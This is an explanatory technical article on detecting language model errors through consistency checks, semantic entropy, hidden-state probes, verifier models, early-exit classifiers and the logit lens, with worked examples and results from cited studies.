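# Detecting language model errors with auxiliary classifiers, probes and disagreement between layers

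## What it means for an internal signal to disagree with an answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation, which can be false. Error detection is the task of estimating whether an answer is correct without knowing the right answer. A common method asks the model the same question several times and treats agreement among the answers as a sign that they are right. This method can miss errors because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Researchers have therefore also looked for evidence in the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer and in the probabilities that a second model assigns to that answer.

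In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, thirty times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" twenty-nine times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. The researchers had also trained a probe, a small classifier that uses numbers from inside the network to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The probe gave its highest score to the single "Blaenavon" answer.

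This case comes from a list of questions that the probe got right, so it illustrates disagreement but doesn't show how often it occurs. A probe can also fail to disagree with a wrong answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe whose scores averaged 0.67 on multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options.

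### From question to answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-14B, one of the models that Xi and colleagues studied, has 40 layers. A hidden state is a token's vector after a given layer.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, set out the arithmetic. Each layer computes a change and adds it to the vector already there:

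h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + change computed by layer ℓ

In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The vectors have the same number of entries at every layer, so a tool built for one layer's hidden states can at least run on another's.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the most recent token by an output matrix. This gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

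p(next token) = softmax(U · h(L))

Here U is the output matrix and L is the number of layers. The model adds one token to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. The resulting answer is the primary output. Middle layers influence it only through the layers above them, and some of the information in a middle-layer state may be lost before the final distribution.

The program must still choose a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. The program divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing and a lower one raises the top token's probability. Suppose three one-word answers have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A temperature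 of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The chance that ten samples all give the first answer is then 38%, compared with 3% at a temperature of 1.

Whether a model gives "the same answer every time" therefore depends on the temperature and the number of samples as well as on the model. Orgad and colleagues drew thirty samples at a temperature of 1. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew fifteen at 0.5 and required all of them to match the greedy answer in meaning. The Welsh example would have failed that standard because of its single Blaenavon answer.

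### Three kinds of dissenting signal

"Disagreement" in this literature means that the model's sampling favours one answer while another quantity, computed from the same network or a second one, counts against it. The definitions below do not depend on whether this means the model "knew" better.

The most direct signal comes from reading an earlier layer as though it were the last. Xie and colleagues apply the model's own output matrix to the hidden state after each layer ℓ, which gives a full distribution over the vocabulary, and take the most probable token as that layer's latent prediction. On a true-or-false question, a model might answer "false" while most of its middle layers decode to "true". A latent prediction that differs from the final answer is a candidate replacement, though it may be a bad one, since the earlier layer can be the one in error. For a longer answer, it is also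 only the next token, and the model would still have to generate the rest.

A probe returns much less. In its usual linear form it multiplies the hidden state h by a list of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Researchers fit w and b on answers already marked right or wrong. The score applies only to the answer the model has just processed, so a low score does not identify a better one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Inside-Out* that recognising an answer as wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one.

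Their case study shows how a probe can still appear to supply an answer. They asked Google's open model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability that the model generates it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
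| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

A probe can rank candidate answers, but something else has to provide them. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and scored "BMW", the model's favourite, close to zero. However, the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, and the probe could rank it only because Gekhman and colleagues had added it to the list by hand. Similarly, the probe could select "Blaenavon" only because one sample in thirty contained it.

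The third signal comes from a verifier model, a second language model that reads the first one's answer. In Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, the example question is the year in which the United States entered the Second World War. Llama-3-8B answers 1942, a year too late. Qwen2.5-7B then processes the question and the answer together in a single pass, and the distribution it computes gives the token "1942" a low probability. Gorbett and Jana summarise such probabilities as a perplexity:

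perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token t))

In this formula, T is the number of answer tokens, and p is the verifier's probability for each token given everything before it. If an answer has two tokens and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, the same as if each token had a probability of 0.1. A high perplexity flags a likely error. Tan and colleagues instead train a probe on the verifier's hidden states.

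Neither version provides a replacement answer. This is partly a matter of choice, because one could look up the verifier's most probable token at each position or let the verifier write its own answer. That would amount to asking a second model the question, which would require extra computation for generation and produce a new answer that also needs checking. Gorbett and Jana define the signal as one number about one given answer, and in that respect it resembles a probe.

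The signals also require different kinds of access. Latent predictions and probes need the hidden states of the model that gave the answer, and Xi and colleagues point out that text-only interfaces to commercial models do not provide them. A verifier needs only the text of the answer, if whoever runs it can read the verifier's own probabilities.

### Ranking errors and calibrating scores

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer. (For a probe that scores correctness, suspicion is 1 minus the score.)

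If a detector gives three errors suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three correct answers scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are nine pairs of one error and one correct answer. The errors at 0.9 and 0.6 score above all three correct answers, which makes six pairs in the right order. The error at 0.3 scores above two correct answers but below the one at 0.5, which makes two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, a perfect detector scores 1, and a tie counts as half a pair.

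A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be unable to tell right from wrong answers to the same question, which matters a great deal for some uses. Suppose the six answers belong to two questions. The model got the hard question wrong twice and right once, and the easy question wrong once and right twice. A detector that gives every answer to the hard question a suspicion of 0.8, and every answer to the easy one 0.2, reaches an AUROC of 0.67 over all six. Its within-question AUROC, which counts only pairs of answers to the same question, is exactly 0.5. In the Volvo table, two correct and four wrong candidates make eight such pairs. The probe orders all eight correctly, while the model's generation probability orders three correctly.

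AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. A correctness score is calibrated if its values match the share of answers that are right, so that 70% of answers scored 0.7 are correct. To measure miscalibration, Xi and colleagues sort the scores into ten equal ranges and compare the average score in each range with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each range. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, which examines miscalibration in medical prediction, distinguishes scores that are too high or too low overall from scores that are too extreme, meaning too close to 0 or 1.

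A detector can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. If the six suspicion scores in the first example were divided by ten, every pair would keep its order and the AUROC would stay at 0.89, but the detector would give its most suspect answer a 9% chance of being wrong in a set where half the answers are wrong. Xi and colleagues found a real case when they applied a probe trained on trivia questions, unchanged, to a set of mathematics problems called MATH-500. Its AUROC was 0.864 and its expected calibration error was 0.398. The model had been right on about 73% of the trivia answers and was right on 94% of the mathematics answers in this comparison. Because so few of the mathematics answers were wrong, most of the calibration error must come from correct answers whose chance of being right the probe greatly underestimated.

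Conversely, if half of all answers are right, a detector that scores every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* rejects an older claim that a classifier must sacrifice calibration to improve discrimination, or vice versa. Rescaling the scores while preserving their order can correct calibration without changing AUROC. However, fitting the rescaling requires answers already marked right or wrong, and it may not work for a different kind of question.

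Which property matters depends on how the signal is used. Choosing among several answers to one question requires a signal that ranks those answers well. Sending the most suspect tenth of all answers to a human reviewer requires one that ranks answers well across questions. A rule such as "withhold any answer with less than an 80% chance of being right" also requires calibrated scores.

### The argument in five premises

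The case for using these signals to catch errors that survive repeated questioning rests on five premises, each of which could fail separately.

1. Consistency checks miss some errors. Tan and colleagues call a wrong answer that a model repeats, in meaning, in every sample a self-consistent error. The practical weight of the whole argument depends on how large a share of a model's errors are of this kind.

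2. Another signal dissents on those errors. A good AUROC over all errors does not establish this, because the detector may owe it to errors that vary from sample to sample, which a consistency check would catch anyway. The signal must also stay quieter on correct answers that the model repeats just as steadily.

3. The signal adds information that the output lacks. A probe might merely recover from the hidden states the same uncertainty that the token probabilities already show. The relevant comparison is with the best score that anyone can compute from the output alone, on the same answers.

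4. The signal does not fail on the same cases. Suppose two detectors each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 9% of errors escape both; if they miss the same errors, 30% do, and the second detector was a waste of money. Independence is not a safe default even between models from different companies: *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports wrong answers that such models share and give with high confidence.

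5. A rule can use the signal at acceptable cost. Training a probe takes labelled answers, and a verifier takes a second model's computing time. False alarms can cost more than either. Imagine 1,000 answers of which 50 are wrong, and a threshold that flags two-thirds of the errors and one-third of the correct answers. It catches about 33 errors and raises about 317 false alarms, so roughly nine out of ten flagged answers are fine.

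## Errors that consistency checks cannot see

A consistency check compares a model's answers with one another to find errors. People can use it on questions that have no verified answers. They can ask the model the same question repeatedly, or ask it logically related questions and look for contradictions. With both methods, some wrong answers produce the same result as right ones.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

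Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the simplest version. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer. The program samples m such solutions, ignores the reasoning and takes a majority vote over the final answers:

chosen answer = the a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i ended in answer a, and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples per question, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. When that holds, the share of samples that gave the winning answer also works as a confidence score. But if the mistaken solutions share one wrong answer, the vote selects it with a high confidence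 score.

Counting votes requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as two different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by grouping the samples by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a smaller language model trained to recognise entailment makes that judgement. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

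SE = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all meanings found. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also tested a version that needs only the text of the answers and sets p(c) to the share of samples with meaning c.

Suppose a program draws ten samples and all of them mean the same thing. There is one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. If the samples split 6–4, it is

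−(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4) = 0.307 + 0.367 ≈ 0.67

The maximum for two meanings is 0.69, which a 5–5 split would give.

Semantic entropy does not depend on which answer is true, so ten answers with the same meaning score 0 whether they are right or wrong. It detects errors only because models' answers usually vary more when they are wrong. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from OPT-30B, an early open model, and found an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on those questions. Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning.

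"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" (Farquhar et al., 2024) targets "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The method's scope excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception or reasons badly in a systematic way.

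### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Logical checks can catch some errors that repetition misses. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed such checks for cases where humans cannot judge the answer itself. They found GPT-4 forecasting sports records that improved and then worsened over the years. A record cannot worsen, so we can tell that at least one of those forecasts is wrong without knowing the future.

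The plainest logical check uses a complement pair, meaning two claims of which exactly one is true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an example about the numbers 61 and 72, in which one claim makes 61 the smaller of the two and the other makes it the larger. Each claim goes separately to a reader, which can be a model or a probe that returns a verdict of true or false. A reader that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and a person can establish this without knowing any arithmetic. There are four possible outcomes:

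| Verdict on the true claim | Verdict on the false claim | Wrong verdicts | Contradiction visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | reject | 0 | no |
| accept | accept | 1 | yes |
| reject | reject | 1 | yes |
| reject | accept | 2 | no |

Gorbett and colleagues call the bottom row a flip. The check detects when a reader is wrong about only one claim, but not when the reader is wrong about both.

Checking more pairs doesn't reveal how many flips there are. If the true and false claims in every pair were swapped, each correct reading would become a flip and each flip a correct reading, but the verdicts would stay the same. Gorbett and colleagues make this argument for two readers, and also derive a minimum rate of shared error for them. The argument holds equally for one reader. The guarantee that contradictory verdicts include an error holds only if exactly one claim in each pair is true. If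 a generated "complement" leaves both claims true, a reader that accepts both has made no mistake.

The check also becomes less useful as readers become more consistent. Training a probe on both claims of each pair pushes it towards giving them opposite verdicts. It then seldom contradicts itself, and nearly all its remaining errors are flips, where both verdicts are wrong. A low rate of contradiction may therefore mean that a reader is accurate, or only that its errors are ones the check cannot detect.

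Probabilities allow a finer version of the test, because the probabilities of a claim and its complement should sum to 1. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) gave such pairs to small open models acting as agents in a simulated discussion. One of them, Qwen3-4B, gave probabilities that summed to 1.18 on average over 2,304 cases. The test can therefore detect inconsistency, but passing it is little evidence that a model is accurate. Imel and Qi point out that a model answering 0.5 to everything is consistent. A model that gives every false claim 0.9 and every true one 0.1 is also consistent, but its squared error is 0.81 on each claim, compared with 0.25 for the model that always answers 0.5.

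Imel and Qi also tried repairing the inconsistency by averaging each answer with 1 minus the answer to the complement, which guarantees that the two results sum to 1. But when they fed the repaired answers back into the simulation, the final answers were more accurate than with the better of the two original wordings for only one model in three.

### How many errors are self-consistent

Tan and colleagues counted the errors that repeated sampling cannot detect. They included an error if fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5 all matched the greedy answer in meaning, where two answers match if each entails the other. They called all other errors inconsistent.

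The study counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and on TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 90 inconsistent and 30 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 30 of each, the self-consistent share rises from a quarter to a half even though the number of self-consistent errors is the same.

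Those models date from 2024, but more recent ones show a similar pattern. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions in several wordings. They found that 60% of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this result did not depend on the exact threshold.

Training models to reason at length before answering may add to the problem. Reasoning models usually differ from other models in many ways at once, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this by using Qwen3, whose reasoning one can switch on or off without changing the model's weights. For each problem, Althoubi computed the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers coincide:

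C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. Six wrong samples split 4–2 between two answers give (12 + 2)/30 = 0.47, and six identical ones give 1.

Switching reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of questions and two model sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, and the figure rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems. This suggests that reasoning does not raise the figure simply by removing the easier errors and leaving problems on which the model tends to repeat one wrong answer anyway.

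When a model reasons, it makes fewer errors, but its wrong answers coincide more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average with reasoning. The two effects roughly cancelled out for voting, so across eight models, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 whether or not the models reasoned. But because wrong answers agree more often with reasoning, consistency checks can miss a larger share of a reasoning model's errors.

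On multiple-choice questions, a model can consistently choose the same position in the list rather than the same answer. A check that repeats the question with the options in a fixed order would count this as agreement on the answer. Althoubi cites experiments by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

### What detectors score on these errors

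Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing detectors could find self-consistent errors. They built two test sets for each model and dataset, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. They compared four detectors, each of which used only the model that had given the answer:

- Token probability is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.
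- Self-assessment shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the option "true".
- Semantic entropy used ten samples at a temperature of 0.5.
- The probe was a small neural network with three layers, not a linear one, trained on the hidden state of the answer's last token. Tan and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on separate validation data.

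They tested the probe on the dataset it was trained on and out of domain, for example on trivia after training on science questions. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, then the range over all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Llama on SciQ: self-consistent errors | Llama on SciQ: inconsistent errors | Range: self-consistent errors | Range: inconsistent errors |
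|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Self-assessment | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, out-of-domain | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Every detector did worse on self-consistent errors in every combination tested. Semantic entropy fell to around chance, while the probe's performance dropped the least and stayed well above chance. Tan and colleagues concluded that one model's hidden states may not hold enough evidence about these errors, so they added a probe on a second model.

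The result for semantic entropy looks more dramatic than it is, because it follows largely from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. They selected answers that never varied and then scored them with a measure of variation. Suppose every selected error has an entropy of exactly 0. No error can then look more suspect than a correct answer. It can only tie with the correct answers that are also unanimous, and each tie counts as half a pair. If a share u of the correct answers is unanimous, the AUROC is u/2, which can never exceed 0.5. The score of 0.46 for Llama on SciQ is what one would expect if 92% of its correct answers were unanimous. (Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, so some of the selected errors must have had a little entropy when the detector scored them.)

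The same selection raises semantic entropy's scores on inconsistent errors. Tan and colleagues classified errors as inconsistent because the sampled answers disagreed, and semantic entropy measures that disagreement. Its scores of 0.82 to 0.92 on these errors are mostly higher than the averages Kuhn and Farquhar obtained on unselected errors. The drop from 0.88 to 0.46 is calculated correctly, but it doesn't measure the size of a newly discovered weakness. Part of the fall in token probability's score has the same origin, since a model rarely repeats an answer fifteen times unless it gives that answer a high probability.

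The probe's scores are more informative, because its training does not tie them to unanimity in any particular way. The probe could still have exploited how the set was selected. Since the errors in the set never vary, any sign that an answer would vary across samples marks it as correct, and a probe trained on the same kind of set could learn this. Inverting the semantic entropy score gives a rough estimate of how well this shortcut performs: 0.54 for Llama on SciQ, and 0.64 in the most extreme case, Mistral-12b on SciQ. The probe scored 0.79 and 0.77 there, so it must have used something else as well. A cleaner test would compare unanimous errors only with unanimous correct answers. Semantic entropy computed from counts would then score exactly 0.5, and any detector that scored higher would be using information that repeated sampling cannot provide.

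Semantic entropy can also do poorly when the errors were not selected for unanimity. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions. With five samples per question, the average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92. Given the choice of questions, this is closer to a worst case than to a typical one, but it shows that the weakness is not solely a result of how Tan and colleagues sorted their errors.

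The exact figures may not fully apply to other settings, because Tan and colleagues tested the detectors on short factual questions and on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that how well they worked depended on both the task and the model.

### How the definition moves the boundary

Whether an answer counts as self-consistent depends on the test, including how many samples it uses. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that all samples agree on it is 77% with five samples, 46% with fifteen and 8% with fifty. Orgad and colleagues sampled thirty answers about the Welsh town, and only one was correct. If they had kept a random fifteen, there would have been a 50% chance of losing the correct answer and seeing a unanimous error.

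Sampling temperature also affects which errors a consistency check misses, because a lower temperature makes the samples more alike. Some errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent would probably have shown variation at a higher temperature. But a higher temperature also makes correct answers less consistent. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked best at 0.5 among the temperatures they tried, because raising the temperature made the samples both more varied and less accurate.

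The judge of equivalence can be too strict or too lenient. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs by hand on 300 generated answers and found it right 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on questions about a given passage. A judge that is too strict splits answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues' judge separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so their method flagged a correct answer. In Tan and colleagues' procedure, a judge that is too strict would move a self-consistent error into the inconsistent group, and one that is too lenient would do the opposite.

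Consistency checks will miss some errors at any sensible temperature, even with as many samples as is practical. But one cannot directly compare counts of these errors from different sampling procedures.

### Agreement as a filter and as a vote

Agreement can still be useful when many errors are consistent, depending on how it is used. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models as agents, which choose actions such as searching for a document before they answer. Each agent ran ten times at a temperature of 0.7 on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two documents. Mehta used these runs to compare a majority vote over three runs with a filter that answers only when all three agree.

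| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered under the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

The vote gained between 0 and 2 points. The filter gained 6 to 14 points for three of the models and about 1 for Gemini. These gains aren't directly comparable, because the filter leaves many questions unanswered. Llama answers 47% of all questions correctly with the filter and 74% without it. The filter makes sense where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, or where someone else can handle the unanswered questions.

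If Llama had the same 73.6% chance of being right on every question, independently in every run, a majority vote over three runs would be right 82.8% of the time, a gain of 9 points. The actual gain was 2 points, so Llama must be right almost every time on some questions and wrong almost every time on others, and a vote changes little on either kind. The filter improves accuracy by discarding questions on which the runs differ, but it keeps those on which they agree on a wrong answer, and these errors limit its accuracy.

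Mehta attributes the consistent errors to early wrong steps. An agent's first search largely decides which documents it will read, and later steps build on those documents. If the model's most probable first query is a poor one, most of the separately sampled runs begin with it, find the same unhelpful document and reach the same wrong answer. In the single-turn arithmetic problems that Wang and colleagues used, a model can reach the answer by several routes, and no search result ties it to one of them. They also drew 40 samples, while Mehta drew three, so the kind of task does not explain all of the difference in gains.

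Some of Mehta's results fit this explanation. Llama's runs took different actions by the second step on half of its tasks, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Only a quarter of Llama's errors came from tasks on which its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 61% of Claude's. Voting also helped Llama most, with a gain of 4.4 points when all ten runs were counted. Gemini's results fit less well. Its runs varied more than Claude's or GPT-5's, but a vote of ten was slightly less accurate than a single run. Agreement at the second step was at best a weak predictor of whether the majority answer would be right, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60.

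Mehta's automatic scoring also somewhat overcounts consistent errors. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the answers it marked as consistently wrong were correct but written differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Mehta only observed the runs, so the role of the first step is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. One test would be to force some runs to start from a different query and see whether the errors become less consistent.

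## Auxiliary classifiers and answers read from earlier layers

One can look for errors by comparing a model's answer with what the same network would have predicted after fewer layers, rather than with other answers. This requires a readout, a rule that turns an earlier layer's hidden state into probabilities over possible answers. Some readouts are auxiliary classifiers trained for this purpose, and others reuse the network's own final step. The idea began in image recognition, where researchers first added predictions from earlier layers for reasons unrelated to finding errors.

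### Side classifiers in image networks

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. During training, a program measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to compute how each weight should change. In a deep network, this correction can become very weak before it reaches the first layers. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network with two auxiliary classifiers attached to middle layers to strengthen the correction there. Each predicted the same 1,000 labels as the last layer, and training minimised

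total loss = final loss + 0.3 · (loss of side classifier 1 + loss of side classifier 2)

The designers discarded both classifiers after training. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) cast doubt on the original reason for them. Training went almost identically with and without them until near the end, when the network with them reached slightly higher accuracy. The paper's explanation is that they act as regularisers, which keep a network from fitting noise in its training data.

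In *BranchyNet*, Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) kept the side classifiers after training and used them to save computation. They trained all the exits together on a weighted sum of their losses. For each new image, the program computes the entropy of the first exit's probabilities, using the same formula as semantic entropy but with labels in place of meanings. If the entropy is below a threshold, the program returns that exit's top label and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it continues to the next exit. On handwritten digits, a small network classified 94% of images at the first exit, and the average time per image on an ordinary processor fell from 3.37 to 0.62 milliseconds with no loss of accuracy. On small colour photographs, a 110-layer network classified only 41% at the first exit, and accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

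### Right early and wrong at the end

Early exits save time when an early layer already gives the correct prediction. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) studied how predictions change between exits, including cases where a correct early prediction turns into a wrong final one. They attached six auxiliary classifiers to standard image networks, at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the total computation. Each classifier shrinks the layer's output and passes it through a single trained layer that gives a probability for every label.

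They trained these classifiers in two ways. The first froze the original network and trained only the new parts, which left the network's final predictions unchanged. The second trained everything together from scratch and added each classifier's loss to the final loss. The weight on each added loss rose from 0.01 to that classifier's share of the computation, so the earliest classifier ended with the smallest weight. Joint training gave more accurate early predictions, but it produces a different network, so only the frozen version can show how an existing network reaches its errors.

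Their main example was VGG-16, a frozen network tested on small photographs with 200 possible labels. It labelled 59% of the photographs correctly. On another 16%, the final label was wrong but at least one of the six early classifiers was right. These cases made up about two-fifths of the network's errors, and up to about half in other combinations of network and dataset. The first classifier correctly labelled one image a banana, for example, but the last layer labelled it ice cream. Maps of the influential parts of the image showed that the first classifier relied on the overall shape and the last layer on details such as the exposed tip.

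Picking the right one of the seven predictions would raise accuracy to 75%, but this requires knowing the correct label. Kaya and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't require the label, stopping at the first prediction whose probability exceeded a threshold. With the frozen network, this rule reached at most 60.4% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the original network. The gain was small because the correct predictions that the network later changed had an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions.

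To detect errors rather than repair them, Kaya and colleagues measured how far the early predictions were from the final one:

confusion = Σᵢ Σ_c |p_final(c) − pᵢ(c)|

Here pᵢ(c) is the probability that early classifier i gives to label c. Suppose there are two labels and the final probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. An early classifier with 0.8 and 0.2 adds 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 to the score, and one with 0.2 and 0.8 adds 1.4. Kaya and colleagues then subtracted the mean score on the training images and divided by the standard deviation, so a score of 0 means the average disagreement on the training images.

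The normalised confusion score averaged 0.71 when VGG-16 was wrong and −0.29 when it was right. Of the 4,135 errors, 5.5% had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction. When Kaya and colleagues used the network's final probability as the detector instead, 24% of the errors had a higher probability than the average correct prediction. This suggests that the early layers contain information about errors that the final probability lacks. The comparison is incomplete, though, because the two cut-offs may flag different shares of correct predictions. The confusion score also rises whenever the early classifiers are wrong and the last layer is right, so it may partly measure how hard an image is.

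In a clearer case, researchers deliberately trained a network to label any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth early classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the last layer 12%. Stopping at the first prediction with a probability above 0.8 raised accuracy to 84%. Early classifiers can therefore reveal when later layers override a correct answer, but this experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary errors happen this way.

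### The logit lens

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so training a separate classifier for every layer is expensive. The logit lens, the method behind Xie and colleagues' latent predictions, dates from 2020 and avoids this cost by reusing the model's own last step. Most models normalise the hidden state before multiplying it by the output matrix U, and the lens does the same at an earlier layer ℓ:

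p_ℓ(next token) = softmax(U · Norm(h(ℓ)))

*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the normalisation that many current models use. The normalisation divides every entry of a vector by the vector's root mean square, then multiplies each entry by its own learned factor. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54, so the division gives about (0.85, 1.13). Like a change of temperature, dividing all entries by the same number changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. The learned factors can change the order as well. A program that leaves out the normalisation can therefore get both the latent prediction and its probability wrong.

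Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, the last hidden state is the one at layer ℓ plus everything that the later layers add:

h(L) = h(ℓ) + sum of the later changes

The logit lens shows the output the model would give if all later layers added nothing. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, these readings move fairly steadily towards the final distribution from layer to layer. Researchers still use the method on much newer models. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the output matrix to the middle layers of open reasoning models to find the depth at which each token's distribution settles.

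Reusing the output matrix has an advantage over training a probe, which can find information that the rest of the network never uses. If the logit lens decodes the right answer, the hidden state holds that answer in a direction that the model's output step reads. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that the evidence is still correlational and does not establish that the later layers use what the lens decodes. The survey also notes that the method assumes middle layers store information in the format that the output step expects, which may be false.

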